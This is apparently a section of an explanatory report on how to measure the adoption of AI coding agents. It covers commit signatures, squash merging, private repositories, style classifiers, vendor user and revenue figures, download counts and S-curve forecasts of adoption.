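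Many developers unintentionally hide an agent's work by letting it edit the files, then reviewing and committing the changes themselves. Git records the name and email address in the developer's settings, but not which program changed the files. The agent's signature is only a line of text in the commit message, so it is missing when the developer writes the message. Some agents can't make commits, so developers always have to commit those agents' changes themselves.

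A project whose commits show no sign of an agent may still contain a guidance file for one. In late 2025, according to Robbes and colleagues, more than 40% of projects with some marker of an agent had none in their commits, though some of these projects may not have been using the agent.

Public counts also miss some of the work that developers throw away, and how much they miss depends on the agent. Codex users tend to revise a change in private and publish it when they are satisfied, while Copilot's agent opens a draft pull request early and revises it in public. As of October 20, 2025, developers had merged 86.6% of Codex's pull requests and 63.2% of Copilot's, or 93.1% of Copilot's excluding drafts. Counts of pull requests therefore often include failed Copilot tasks but omit failed Codex tasks.

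### Squash merging

Suppose an agent makes four signed commits on a branch and the developer adds a fifth. A colleague then squash-merges the pull request, which replaces the five commits with a single new one that has its own message. The main version of the project now has one signed commit instead of four if the new message keeps the agent's line, and none if it leaves the line out. Amplifying lists this omission as one of the reasons its counts are too low.

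A pull request keeps its branch name and labels after the merge, so squashing affects counts of pull requests much less than counts of commits. Robbes and colleagues used this to recover squashed agent work in their sample. A plain search for signed commits can't recover that work, so a team that started squashing its pull requests would appear to have stopped using agents.

### Agents that use the developer's name

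A cloud agent such as Devin works through its own account, but a command-line agent runs on the developer's computer, where Git already has the developer's name and permission to send changes to GitHub. When the agent makes a commit, Git handles it as if the developer had typed the command, so only a deliberate addition, such as a co-author line, shows that an agent was involved.

As of June 2026, Amplifying had found no such mark for Windsurf, Gemini CLI and ten other agents. But in October 2025 Robbes and colleagues had already found about 3,500 commits that named "gemini-cli" as author or co-author, and by November 2026 the index counted Gemini CLI. So an agent with no known mark may have one that a tracker hasn't found yet. Once the tracker finds it, the agent's past output can enter the all-time total in one step, raising the total without any extra work that week.

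Amplifying warns that an agent with millions of past pull requests can drop to almost nothing in the weekly count if its users switch to its command-line version, which leaves no public mark. This could also explain the collapse in the Copilot agent's count in November, since GitHub had just made it easier to move a session between the web, the command line and the editor.

### Private repositories

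Private repositories hide more agent work than any other cause. GitHub's *Octoverse* report for 2025 found that 81.5% of all contributions were in private repositories, even though 63% of repositories were public, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*. The average private repository thus had about 7.5 times as many contributions as the average public one.

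The 18.5% public share helps to explain why outsiders found only 9 million of the agents' 110 million pull requests, or 8%. If the same share of those pull requests was in public repositories, about 20 million were public, and outsiders found 44% of them. This is a rough calculation, because the 18.5% is a year older and covers contributions of every kind.

Agents' work may also be private more often than other work. Robbes and colleagues point out that agents are expensive, and open-source contributors may have to pay for their own subscriptions, while many companies pay for their employees'. Some developers argue that spending more than $1,000 per person per month can be worth it, but few hobbyists would spend that much. Robbes and colleagues suggest looking at open-source projects that receive many contributions from companies, as the nearest public substitute for company code.

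### How the visible share changes measured growth

The amount of agent work that a method finds is the visible share times the true amount:

observed output = visible share × true output

Dividing the equation for a later date by the equation for an earlier one gives the growth:

observed growth = growth of the visible share × true growth

LangPop's search found 32 times as many signed Claude Code commits in the last week of July 2026 as a year earlier. The table uses invented numbers of about the same size to show what a 32-fold rise could mean. In each row, the search finds 125,000 commits a week in the first year and 4 million in the second.

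| Visible share | True commits per week | True growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 25% to 50% | 500,000 to 8 million | 16-fold |
| Stays at 50% | 250,000 to 8 million | 32-fold |
| Falls from 50% to 25% | 250,000 to 16 million | 64-fold |

The difference looks smaller when expressed as a doubling time. A 32-fold rise in a year is five doublings, or one every 2.4 months. If the visible share doubled over that year, the true amount doubled every three months, and if the share halved, the true amount doubled every two months.

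There is also a limit to how much a rising visible share can exaggerate growth, because the share can't go above 100%. If a search found a quarter of all agent work at the start, true growth is at least a quarter of observed growth, so an observed 32-fold rise means at least an 8-fold rise. This limit helps little when the initial share is tiny, as it is for agent work in public and private repositories together. There is no limit to how much a falling share can understate growth, because a method can stop detecting an agent completely while its use grows.

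The visible share of agent work can change when developers switch agents, even if they all keep the same settings. If one agent signs 90% of its work and another signs 10%, the visible share is 26% when the first does 20% of all agent work and 74% when it does 80%. Signed output would almost triple with no increase in agent work. This has probably happened to some extent since 2025, as JetBrains' surveys found a large shift to Claude Code, which signs by default. If a developer moved to it from an agent that doesn't sign, searches for signatures would count their output as new agent work.

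There is little direct evidence of how the visible share has changed. In the sample that Robbes and colleagues use, 61% of projects with an agent's files also had a visible agent commit in February 2026, and 65% did in early April. Part of this relative increase of only 7% may have occurred because projects had more time to make a first signed commit. These figures also don't measure the share of individual commits that agents sign.

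### Dated changes in what agents sign

A few changes have known dates, so a reader can check whether a curve bends at the same time.

Claude Code's workflow didn't include pull requests until September 29, 2025, according to Robbes and colleagues. Before then, most users who wanted a pull request presumably opened it themselves. Outside counts of Claude Code's weekly pull requests rose almost 250-fold, from about 7,700 in September 2025 to 1.9 million in late November 2026. In JetBrains' surveys, the share of developers who used Claude Code at work only about tripled between September 2025 and summer 2026. Heavier use per person must explain a lot of the gap, but some of the rise is probably work that didn't show up in these counts before.

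It's FOSS reports that Microsoft added a setting for Copilot's co-author line to VS Code with version 1.110 in March 2026, and that its developers approved a change on April 16 to turn the setting on by default. Users complained that the line appeared on commits for which they hadn't used Copilot, in some cases even though they had turned off its chat features. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* says that Microsoft reversed the decision with version 1.119.

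A chart of Copilot's co-author lines could therefore show a jump in spring 2026 and a drop afterward, both largely unrelated to agents. The visible share can't account for the extra lines, because they came from work that no agent did. An analyst would have to subtract the false matches before applying the growth formula, or leave those months out.

### Recognizing AI-written code by its style

A classifier is a program that reads a piece of code and estimates how likely it is that an AI wrote it, even if the code carries no signature. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained one for functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job, in the programming language Python. The journal *Science* published a revised version of the study in January 2026 (Daniotti et al., 2026).

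The researchers trained the classifier on code whose origin they knew. They collected about 4,000 functions written by human programmers, including code from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. They then had one language model describe each function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. Because the two functions in each pair do nearly the same job, the classifier had to learn to distinguish AI code from human code by style rather than by subject.

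The classifier uses GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code, to turn each function into a list of numbers that reflect its words, its comments and how data moves between its variables. A final step converts the numbers into a probability that an AI wrote the function.

The published version scored 0.96 on a common measure called AUC, using examples held back from training. This means that, given one AI-written function and one human-written function picked at random, the classifier rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time. The score doesn't measure how many human functions the classifier wrongly flags, which depends on where the researchers set the cutoff. It may also be slightly too high, because in the 2025 version Daniotti and colleagues seem to have used the same held-back examples to choose the best version of the classifier.

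The study covered code from 2019 to 2024 by about 100,000 developers in the United States and samples of 2,000 developers per year in each of five other countries. It included only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines. In the United States, the estimated share of AI-written functions rose from about 5% in 2022 to 29% at the end of 2024, according to *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, which led the study. The table gives the estimates for the end of 2024 from both versions.

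| Country | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% | 29% |
| France | 23.2% | 24% |
| Germany | 24.3% | 23% |
| India | 21.6% | 20% |
| Russia | 15.4% | 15% |
| China | 11.7% | 12% |

The number of functions fell from 31 million in the first version to 5 million in the second, but no country's estimate moved by more than two points. France and Germany changed places, so their order is not meaningful. The gap between the United States and China is far too large to come from the choice of sample. However, many Chinese developers use another website, Gitee, and those on GitHub may not be typical. Both versions use the same method and would share its errors, so they are not independent checks on the classifier.

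### Correcting for false alarms and misses

Any classifier flags some human code by mistake and misses some AI code. If its error rates are known, a short formula can correct the overall share. Let *y* be the true share of AI-written functions, *t* the share of AI functions that the classifier flags and *f* the share of human functions that it flags by mistake. The share of all functions that it flags, *d*, is then

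d = t × y + f × (1 − y)

Solving for *y* gives the correction that Daniotti and colleagues use:

y = (d − f) / (t − f)

In an invented example, a classifier flags 90% of AI-written functions and 5% of human-written ones. If it flags 30% of all functions, the corrected AI share is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 29.4%. Out of 1,000 functions, 294 would be AI-written, and the classifier would flag 265 of them, along with 35 of the 706 human-written ones. The 29 misses and 35 false alarms nearly cancel out, so the correction hardly changes the result.

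Correcting for false alarms matters much more when AI code is rare. If the classifier flagged 9% of functions two years earlier, the corrected share for that year is 4.7%, because about half of the flagged functions were false alarms. In that case, the flagged share rose 3.3-fold over the two years while the corrected share rose 6.3-fold, so uncorrected false alarms make growth look too slow.

The 2022 figure is also sensitive to the classifier's error rate. If the classifier actually flags 7% of human-written functions as AI-written, the corrected share for 2022 falls from 4.7% to 2.4%, while the share for late 2024 falls only from 29.4% to 27.7%. Growth would then be more than 11-fold. This is a reason to trust the 29% for the United States in late 2024 more than any growth rate calculated from the 5% in 2022.

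The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same, which is unlikely because AI models keep changing. The training examples came from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. Daniotti et al. also tested the classifier on code from real chatbot conversations and from newer models. The newer models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and o3, according to the files in *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026). The classifier still worked, but somewhat less accurately, and retraining it on code from the newer models helped.

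Suppose AI writes half of all functions, but the invented classifier catches only 70% of the code from a new generation of models. It would flag 37.5% of all functions. A researcher who still corrected with the old rate of 90% would estimate that AI wrote 38% of functions, not 50%. An old classifier would therefore tend to understate recent growth, and by late 2026 the models behind coding agents are several generations newer than those in the original training data.

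### Why a classifier can't single out agents

The classifier analyzes only the finished function. A developer can get the same function from the same model by accepting a completion, by copying it from a chat or by giving an agent the whole task, and nothing in the code shows which of these happened. Some newer classifiers are designed to identify the model that wrote a piece of code, but that doesn't show which kind of tool the developer used, because one model can power all three.

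Nearly all of the AI code behind the 29% must have come from completion and chat, not agents. The data end in December 2024, two months before the first version of Claude Code, and the sharpest increases followed the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. A curve that joined the 29% to counts of signed agent commits from 2025 would wrongly show AI-written code collapsing just as agents spread.

The units also differ, because the study measures a share of new or mostly rewritten Python functions. It therefore misses a two-line bug fix that an agent makes in a long function, and anything an agent writes in JavaScript. The classifier can detect unsigned and squashed work in public repositories, but using it on private ones requires the owner's help.

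Robbes and colleagues suggest looking for other clues to unsigned agent work, such as unusually thorough commit messages, emojis or a sudden change in how often a project gets commits. Signed commits could serve as training examples for a classifier that detects such work. But the classifier would learn from commits where people left the signature on, and people who remove it may also rewrite the message. A project that starts to require detailed messages might also look as if it had adopted an agent.

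### Logs from editors and companies

Logs record the work before it reaches a repository, so signatures, squash merging and private repositories don't affect them. An editor's log might show when the editor displayed a suggestion and that the developer accepted it. This makes it possible to distinguish code completion from agent work, which a classifier can't do.

Most early studies that used logs were about code completion. Robbes and colleagues cite figures from Meta, where developers accepted 22% of the suggestions from an internal tool called CodeCompose, and the tool generated 8% of the company's code. The two percentages are easy to confuse, but a tool with a high acceptance rate can still write little code if it rarely makes suggestions. Other research found that acceptance rate was the best predictor of how productive about 2,000 Copilot users felt, and a team that built its own editor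 extension collected data from 1,200 users to study the models' mistakes. Of these figures, only Meta's 8% is a share of all code, and it covers one company.

JetBrains has followed 800 developers for two years. A study like this can show how the same people change their habits, whereas the company's surveys reach different people each time. It is less suited to estimating how many developers use agents, because people whose editor sends data to its maker aren't a random sample of developers, and even in a random sample of 800, a share of 40% would have a margin of error of more than three points. A log from one editor can also miss an agent that runs in a separate terminal window. The editor may record that a file changed but not what changed it, and a developer who hands most work to such an agent could look inactive.

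Agents also keep their own, more detailed logs. Codex records the developer's prompts and every tool call. Its pull requests link to these records, but only people with access to the account on OpenAI's servers can open them. Robbes and colleagues describe how several agents let users send such data to a system of their choice, or run their own program whenever the agent takes a certain step. A company could use this to collect complete data on its own staff's use of agents, though they expect it to take a lot of work.

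Such a company could measure its visible share by taking all commits that its logs link to an agent and counting how many carry a mark. For the imaginary company with ten developers, the result was 60%. Repeating the count every few months would show how much of the growth in signed commits came from greater use of agents. The result would be hard to apply elsewhere, because a company's rules about signatures and squash merging tend to cover all of its developers, and another company may have the opposite rules.

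## What the companies that sell the tools report

The companies that sell coding agents have the most complete logs, which cover work on both public and private code. They know who signs in and how much each customer uses the agents and pays for them. But they publish only a few of these numbers, and they often change the unit between announcements.

### The published figures by date

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, reports on Copilot in its quarterly calls with investors. It counted over 26 million Copilot users in October 2025, according to a summary by VectorShift. TechSpot's *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off* gives 4.7 million paid subscribers for January 2026, up 75% from about 2.7 million a year earlier. In April, nearly 140,000 organizations used Copilot, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q3 Earnings*. On its July call, Microsoft (2026) reported 50 million users.

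OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) gives the clearest figure for Codex, more than 5 million weekly users on June 2. The rest of the series comes from statements by OpenAI and its staff, reported in four Chinese news articles: Huxiu's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, ifeng's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) and Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026).

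The published figures for Claude Code are in dollars. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives the figure for February 2026, and Huxiu's August article gives the later ones.

| Date | Product | Quantity | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Copilot | paid subscribers | about 2.7 million | calculated from TechSpot |
| October 2025 | Copilot | users | over 26 million | VectorShift |
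| Start of 2026 | Codex | weekly users | about 600,000 | Huxiu |
| January 2026 | Copilot | paid subscribers | 4.7 million | TechSpot |
| February 2026 | Codex | weekly users | under 1 million | 董 |
| February 2026 | Claude Code | annualized revenue | over $2.5 billion | Morningstar |
| End of March 2026 | Claude Code | annualized revenue | over $6 billion | Huxiu |
| End of April 2026 | Claude Code | annualized revenue | over $10 billion | Huxiu |
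| April 2026 | Copilot | organizations | nearly 140,000 | CRN |
| June 2026 | Codex | weekly users | over 5 million | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Claude Code | annualized revenue | over $14 billion | Huxiu |
| July 16, 2026 | Codex and ChatGPT Work | active users | over 9 million | ifeng |
| July 29, 2026 | Copilot | users | 50 million | Microsoft |
| August 2026 | Codex, probably with ChatGPT Work | weekly users | 20 million | Huxiu |

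This table can't be used to rank the three products. Copilot's 50 million and Codex's 20 million are counts of different kinds of user, and neither can be compared with a figure in dollars.

### Copilot's 50 million users

Microsoft didn't say what period its count of 50 million Copilot users covers. The count may include everyone who has ever switched Copilot on, in which case it can't fall. It nearly doubled between October 2025 and July 2026. Over part of that time, the share of professional developers using Copilot at work fell from 29% to 21% in JetBrains' surveys. Both can be correct if many of the new users were students, hobbyists or people who tried Copilot once.

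Most Copilot users don't pay. The 4.7 million paid subscribers in January were less than a fifth of the 26 million users Microsoft had already counted in October. Neither figure is a count of people who use agents, because a Copilot user, paying or not, may only use code completion.

### What "active" means for Codex

A weekly count is better because it leaves out people who have stopped using the tool. But someone who tries one small task still counts the same as the average Claude Code user, who, according to Anthropic, uses the tool 20 hours a week.

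Of the 5 million weekly Codex users OpenAI counted for June, about 20% were what it calls knowledge workers, who mostly used it for things like reports, spreadsheets and presentations. That leaves about 4 million developers. The number of knowledge workers was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers, so the total was already becoming a worse measure of coding.

In July OpenAI moved the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop program, launched ChatGPT Work for general office tasks, and began to report a combined number of active users for Codex and ChatGPT Work. As ifeng pointed out, OpenAI didn't say whether "active" meant daily, weekly or something else, or what a person had to do to be counted. 董 describes the same figures as weekly. OpenAI also didn't say how many of the new users were ChatGPT customers who had used one of the new functions for the first time.

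OpenAI was also giving away extra usage at the time. When the count reached 6 million users, it reset everyone's usage limits and suspended the five-hour limit on several paid plans. It reset the limits again at 7 and 8 million. On July 14, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that use of its agents had grown 2.5-fold in a week. The number of users can't have grown nearly that much, since it was already above 5 million in early June and was about 8 million by July 14. The average user must have run the agents more, which isn't surprising after OpenAI loosened the limits.

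The head of Codex at OpenAI gave the August figure of 20 million and described them as Codex users. But Huxiu adds that internal data obtained by CNBC showed about 20 million weekly users for OpenAI's coding and work agents together. The apparent quadrupling in eleven weeks, from 5 million in June to 20 million in August, therefore probably compares users of one product with users of two.

### Licenses that nobody opens

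Paid subscriptions show that somebody thought the product was worth money, which makes them seem like firmer evidence, but when an employer pays, the buyer isn't the user. A company may buy a seat for every engineer and find that a third of them never sign in.

Bundling makes the number of seats sold an even less reliable measure of use. Microsoft's E7 suite combines its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, with security and management software. Two months after launch, customers had bought millions of seats. If a company buys the suite for the security software, its employees get the assistant too. Microsoft calls a customer's usage "high" when more than 80% of its users are active in a month, so a customer can meet that standard even if nearly a fifth of its users don't use the assistant that month.

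On the same call, Microsoft reported 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot and 50 million users for GitHub Copilot, a separate product that is easily confused with the first. It also said it would combine its Copilot products, including one for code, in a single app. If Microsoft later reports only a total for the app, it may be impossible to tell how many of those counted are programmers.

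The count of 140,000 organizations has a different weakness, because a firm with one Copilot seat counts the same as a bank with ten thousand seats.

Adding up several companies' totals counts some people more than once. For example, a developer who gets Copilot through work and pays for Claude Code at home is a subscriber to both. JetBrains' summer figures for use at work add up to 110% for seven products, which suggests that such overlaps are common.

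### Annualized revenue: a worked example

Annualized revenue, or run rate, usually means the latest month's revenue times twelve. For a fast-growing company, this is much higher than what it earned over the past year.

Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). By the definition above, that means about $750 million in December. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $4.585 billion, according to Sacra, which cites the securities filing Anthropic published in October 2026 for its public share offering. The run rate was almost twice the year's revenue, but the two figures are consistent. If revenue grew by about 16% every month and reached $750 million in December, the total for the year would be roughly $4.6 billion.

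The run rate was also a poor forecast. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly four times what the run rate implied for a full year.

Anthropic's announced run rate describes its pace in May well. Fortune (2026) gives the rate for that month as $47 billion. Revenue in the second quarter was $11.555 billion, and four such quarters would make $46.2 billion. But it was wrong to report that Anthropic "makes $47 billion a year", because the company hadn't yet earned that much in a year. Its revenue for the whole first half was $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

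Dividing Claude Code's run rates by twelve in the same way gives revenue of about $210 million for February, $500 million for March, $830 million for April and $1.17 billion for June. With $1 billion assumed for May, the five months come to about $3.7 billion, a little under a quarter of Anthropic's revenue for the half-year. These estimates are rough because most of the published figures are given as "over" a round number.

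It is also unclear how much revenue to attribute to Claude Code. Anthropic sells subscriptions that cover both its chatbot and Claude Code, so any figure for the agent depends on how those payments are divided. Companies such as Cursor's maker also buy models from Anthropic and resell them inside their own agents. Part of what their customers pay therefore goes on to Anthropic, and adding up the revenue of all agent makers counts that part twice.

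Claude Code's revenue grew much faster than its number of users. Its revenue run rate rose more than fivefold between February and June, while in JetBrains' surveys the share of developers who used it at work roughly doubled between January and summer. A likely reason, offered by Morningstar's analyst, is that customers were using more tokens per task. Revenue alone can't show how much growth came from new users rather than heavier use by existing ones.

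### Usage billing and tokens

In the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft began to charge Copilot customers for usage as well as for seats. It then told investors that Copilot revenue "accelerated over 60% quarter-over-quarter". The wording is odd, but even if it means that revenue grew by over 60%, the new charge would be expected to bring in more revenue from the same amount of work. Microsoft gave no dollar figure, and The Decoder notes that the company generally doesn't break out its AI numbers.

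According to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Microsoft said on its October earnings call that credit use by agent features on GitHub had more than doubled. Credits, the units in which Microsoft bills usage, measure the agents' work more directly than revenue does, but the count also depends on how many credits the seller charges for a task and how wasteful customers are. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the same call that he didn't want customers "token-maxxing", or running up tokens for their own sake.

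Token volumes avoid the question of price, but they include wasted tokens. Microsoft said in July that its own coding model, which millions of developers had used in Copilot, got more of its code accepted while using 10% fewer tokens in the median case. If everyone switched to a model like that, token volumes would fall even though developers got at least as much done.

Published token figures also tend to cover far more than coding. Microsoft reported that Foundry, its platform for building AI programs, had four times as many customers using tokens at a rate of a trillion a year as it had a year earlier. But companies use Foundry for much more than writing software, and the telephone company Telefónica, for example, has built agents on it that help run its network.

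### Downloads as a public substitute

Outsiders who don't trust company figures can look at downloads. Many command-line agents are available from package registries, public collections of installable software that normally publish how often each package was downloaded. Anyone can check these counts, and they include users who work only in private repositories.

Download counts can overstate how many people use an agent, because a registry counts requests for a file and most software teams have machines that make such requests all day. When a developer proposes a change, an automated build usually starts on a clean temporary computer, installs everything the project needs and runs the tests. If the project's list of required software includes an agent, every build downloads it again.

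If 20 developers at a company each install an agent once in a month, and each copy then updates itself four times, the registry counts 100 downloads. If the company also runs 150 automated builds a day, and each one installs the agent to review changes, that adds 4,500 downloads in 30 days. The registry then shows 4,600 downloads for 20 people. If the maker starts publishing a new version every day, the developers' own downloads rise from 100 to about 600 with no new users.

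If each of Pi's 4.5 million weekly downloads were a different person, Pi would be almost as popular as Codex was in June. That is hard to believe, because Pi is missing from Amplifying's ranking of agents by output.

Download counts can also understate use. A large company may download a package once and distribute copies internally, and people who install an agent as a desktop app don't download it from the registry. A change in how a maker distributes its agent can therefore affect the download trend as much as a change in its popularity.

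Installation and download counts from stores for editor extensions have similar problems. A total of installations to date includes people who removed the extension after a day, and it may count a developer again when they get a new laptop. Where a store counts automatic updates as downloads, the total grows faster for an extension that is updated often than for one that is updated once a month.

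### How Anthropic calculates Claude's share of its code

AI companies also publish how much of their own code their models write. Anthropic's October 2026 *S-1* says that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Ducellier (2026) put that figure in the headline of a report on the filing, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*. Companies can be sued for false statements in such a filing, which is some reason to believe the figure. But no regulator has checked it, and the cover page warns that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged the accuracy of the prospectus.

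Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, put Claude's share of the company's merged code at more than 80% for May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The best explanation of how Anthropic measures this share is in a footnote, which defines it as the number of lines merged into production code that the company can attribute to Claude, divided by all lines merged.

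Anthropic considers this method conservative because its attribution system misses some lines that Claude wrote and because the lines not attributed to Claude include code that other programs generated automatically. In an invented example of 1,000 merged lines, the system attributes 820 to Claude and misses another 40 that Claude wrote. Ordinary programs generated 60, and people typed 80. The published share would be 82%. Leaving out the generated lines and adding the missed ones would raise it to 860 out of 940, or 91%.

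According to the same footnote, Anthropic's leaders were already saying 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code, which engineers write quickly and often throw away. So the rise from "over 80%" in May to "over 90%" in September may be partly a change of definition, unless the filing's count of contributions uses exactly the same method as the footnote's count of merged lines.

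Output per engineer gives a further reason for caution. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The figure in the filing for the third quarter is over 45 times. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would therefore have merged 800 in the second quarter, with up to 160 not attributed to Claude, and over 4,500 in the third. If just under 10% of the third-quarter code was not attributed to Claude, that would still be more than 400 lines a day. Engineers who hand most of their work to an agent are not typing four times as much as before. Either most of the unattributed code is generated or misattributed, or the two measures are inconsistent.

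A line count also gives little indication of who did the thinking. An engineer may describe a feature, reject two attempts and approve the third without writing any of the code. Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

### Why AI laboratories are unusual employers

Anthropic's engineers could use Claude Mythos Preview before its release. They work next to the people who build the agent and can get faults fixed, and the company's code is at most five years old. A bank with thirty-year-old programs and strict rules about outside software has none of these advantages.

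The laboratories also sell the tools they are measuring. OpenAI said in June that 98% of its employees used Codex agents and that use by staff who aren't developers had grown 137-fold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, stresses that every figure came from OpenAI. The 98% is a share of people, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 90%, which is a share of code. It would also be the same whether each employee gave an agent one task a week or fifty a day.

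Developers elsewhere report lower shares. Their own rough estimates in JetBrains' summer survey averaged 47%, about half of Anthropic's figure.

Figures from other large companies are older and use different definitions. Meta's 8% covered one internal completion tool. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Most of that code must have come from completion tools at the time, so the figure has little to do with agents.

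In April 2025, Nadella estimated that software had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories for some projects. Taken literally, that is a share of all code, which rises more slowly than a share of new code. If a company has 10 million lines and adds 1 million in a year, AI could write every new line and still account for only about 9% of the total. Nadella may well have meant new code, but a comparison with Anthropic's 90% depends on which he meant.

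## How fast adoption is growing

Agents' share of pull requests on GitHub rose from 17% in March 2026 to just over 40% in September, an increase of almost four percentage points a month. Growth has to slow down, because at that pace the share would pass 100% in early 2028. Any forecast depends heavily on where one assumes the slowdown will happen.

### The S-shaped curve

A new technology usually spreads slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it approaches its final level. Griliches (1957) used the logistic curve to describe this pattern in *Hybrid Corn*, a study of how American farmers switched to hybrid seed, and economists have often used the curve since. In Iowa, hybrids went from 6% of the corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940.

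The formula for the curve is

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where *P* is the share at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling that the share approaches, *b* is the speed and *a* places the curve in time. While *P* is small, growth is almost exponential. It is steepest when *P* is half of *K*. Rearranging the formula and taking the natural logarithm gives a straight line:

ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt

If the ceiling is 100%, the left side is called the log-odds. A share of 10% has log-odds of −2.2, 50% has 0 and 90% has 2.2, so going from 10% to 50% takes as long as going from 50% to 90%.

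Griliches plotted the data for each state and tried different ceilings until the points formed a straight line. Iowa had a ceiling of 100% and a speed of 1.02 a year, which means the share took about four years to rise from 12% to 88% of its ceiling. Alabama had a ceiling of 80%, half the speed and a start 12 years later. Griliches treated the curve as a summary of the data, like a more sophisticated average. He had figures for most of the transition in each state, whereas for coding agents only the early part of the curve exists so far.

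### Two points and three ceilings

With a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds of GitHub's share rose from ln(0.17/0.83) = −1.59 in March to ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41 in September, a rise of 1.18 in six months, or about 0.2 a month. Reaching 90% would require a further rise of 2.60, which at that rate would take 13 months, until October 2027.

If the ceiling is 60%, the same two shares give ln(0.17/0.43) = −0.93 and ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.69, so the speed is 0.27 a month. The share would reach 54%, nine-tenths of its ceiling, in less than six months and hardly grow after that.

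| Ceiling | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 | December 2026 | March 2027 | September 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | 27% | 40% | 55% | 68% | 88% |
| 80% | 17% | 27% | 40% | 53% | 63% | 75% |
| 60% | 17% | 28% | 40% | 49% | 55% | 59% |

All three curves match GitHub's two figures exactly, but this isn't evidence for any of them, because a line can always be drawn through two points. A figure for June wouldn't help much to choose between them, since they differ by only about one percentage point that month. The speed of growth is also uncertain, because GitHub gave the September share only as more than 40%. If it was 45%, the curve with a ceiling of 100% would reach 90% in about ten months instead of 13.

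This is a general problem with S-shaped curves. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data contain much information about the initial growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the turning point. In one example, the curves grow identically until they reach half of their ceilings, so no one could tell them apart even with perfect early data. In a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real one arrived. Real forecasts have failed in the same way, including one from July 2020 that predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. The actual number was at least ten times as high.

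*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that curve-fitting programs often choose too low a ceiling, and advises preferring the fit with the highest one. For GitHub, that would favor a ceiling of 100%, but ordinary bots and undetected agents make actually reaching 100% unlikely.

Claw Times (2026) provides a rough third data point, reporting third-hand that agents opened about 4 million pull requests in September 2025 and more than 17 million in March 2026. heise's *GitHub* (2025) gives 43 million accepted pull requests a month for 2025. More than that must have been opened, so the agents' share in September was probably below 9%. Extended back to that month, the curve with a 100% ceiling gives 6% and the one with a 60% ceiling gives 4%. Both are possible, so this point doesn't show which curve is right.

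### Four points for established projects

Robbes and colleagues provide a better test because they repeated their search for traces of coding agents on nearly the same projects. Between February 21 and early April 2026, their conservative estimate of adoption among established projects rose from 22.20% to 26.46%, an increase of 0.17 log-odds a month. At that rate, it would reach 90% in November 2027.

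The next search was a small test of this line, which predicts 33.0% for the end of May. The result was 31.6%. Adding a constant number of percentage points per day would have predicted 32.2%, which is slightly closer.

Using the whole series from October 2025 lowers the speed to 0.13 a month and moves the 90% date to spring 2028. The table compares this logistic curve with an exponential one. Both curves are set to pass through the first and last points, so only the two middle points can be used to test them.

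| Date | Measured | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| February 21, 2026 | 22.2% | 23.3% | 22.9% |
| Early April 2026 | 26.5% | 26.7% | 26.2% |
| End of May 2026 | 31.6% | 31.6% | 31.6% |

The exponential curve fits about as well, although it would pass 100% in May 2027. These data show that growth is fast but not where it will slow down.

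The latest figures also fit a third description, in which a constant share of the projects that have not yet adopted an agent does so each month. That share was about 4% a month from February to April and again from April to May. If it stayed constant, established projects would reach 90% adoption in summer 2030, two years later than on the logistic curve. The logistic curve assumes that adoption gets easier as more projects adopt, for example because developers copy each other. Four data points are too few to tell whether that is true here. Adoption also can't reach 100%, because some projects in the sample are inactive.

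AI World found that the agents' share of pull requests in critical open-source projects rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. If the log-odds kept rising at the same rate, 0.24 a month, the share would reach 90% in November 2027. This nearly matches the date from GitHub's figures, but both calculations assume a ceiling of 100%. The 2% is also rounded, and if the true share was between 1.5% and 2.5%, the date could fall anywhere from September 2027 to February 2028. In all of these series, some of the measured growth may come from a change in the share of agents' work that is visible.

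### Old projects that convert and new ones that arrive

The share of projects that use agents can rise because existing projects start using them or because new projects use them from the beginning. The estimates above for established projects measure only the first kind of growth, because the sample contains no project created after August 2025.

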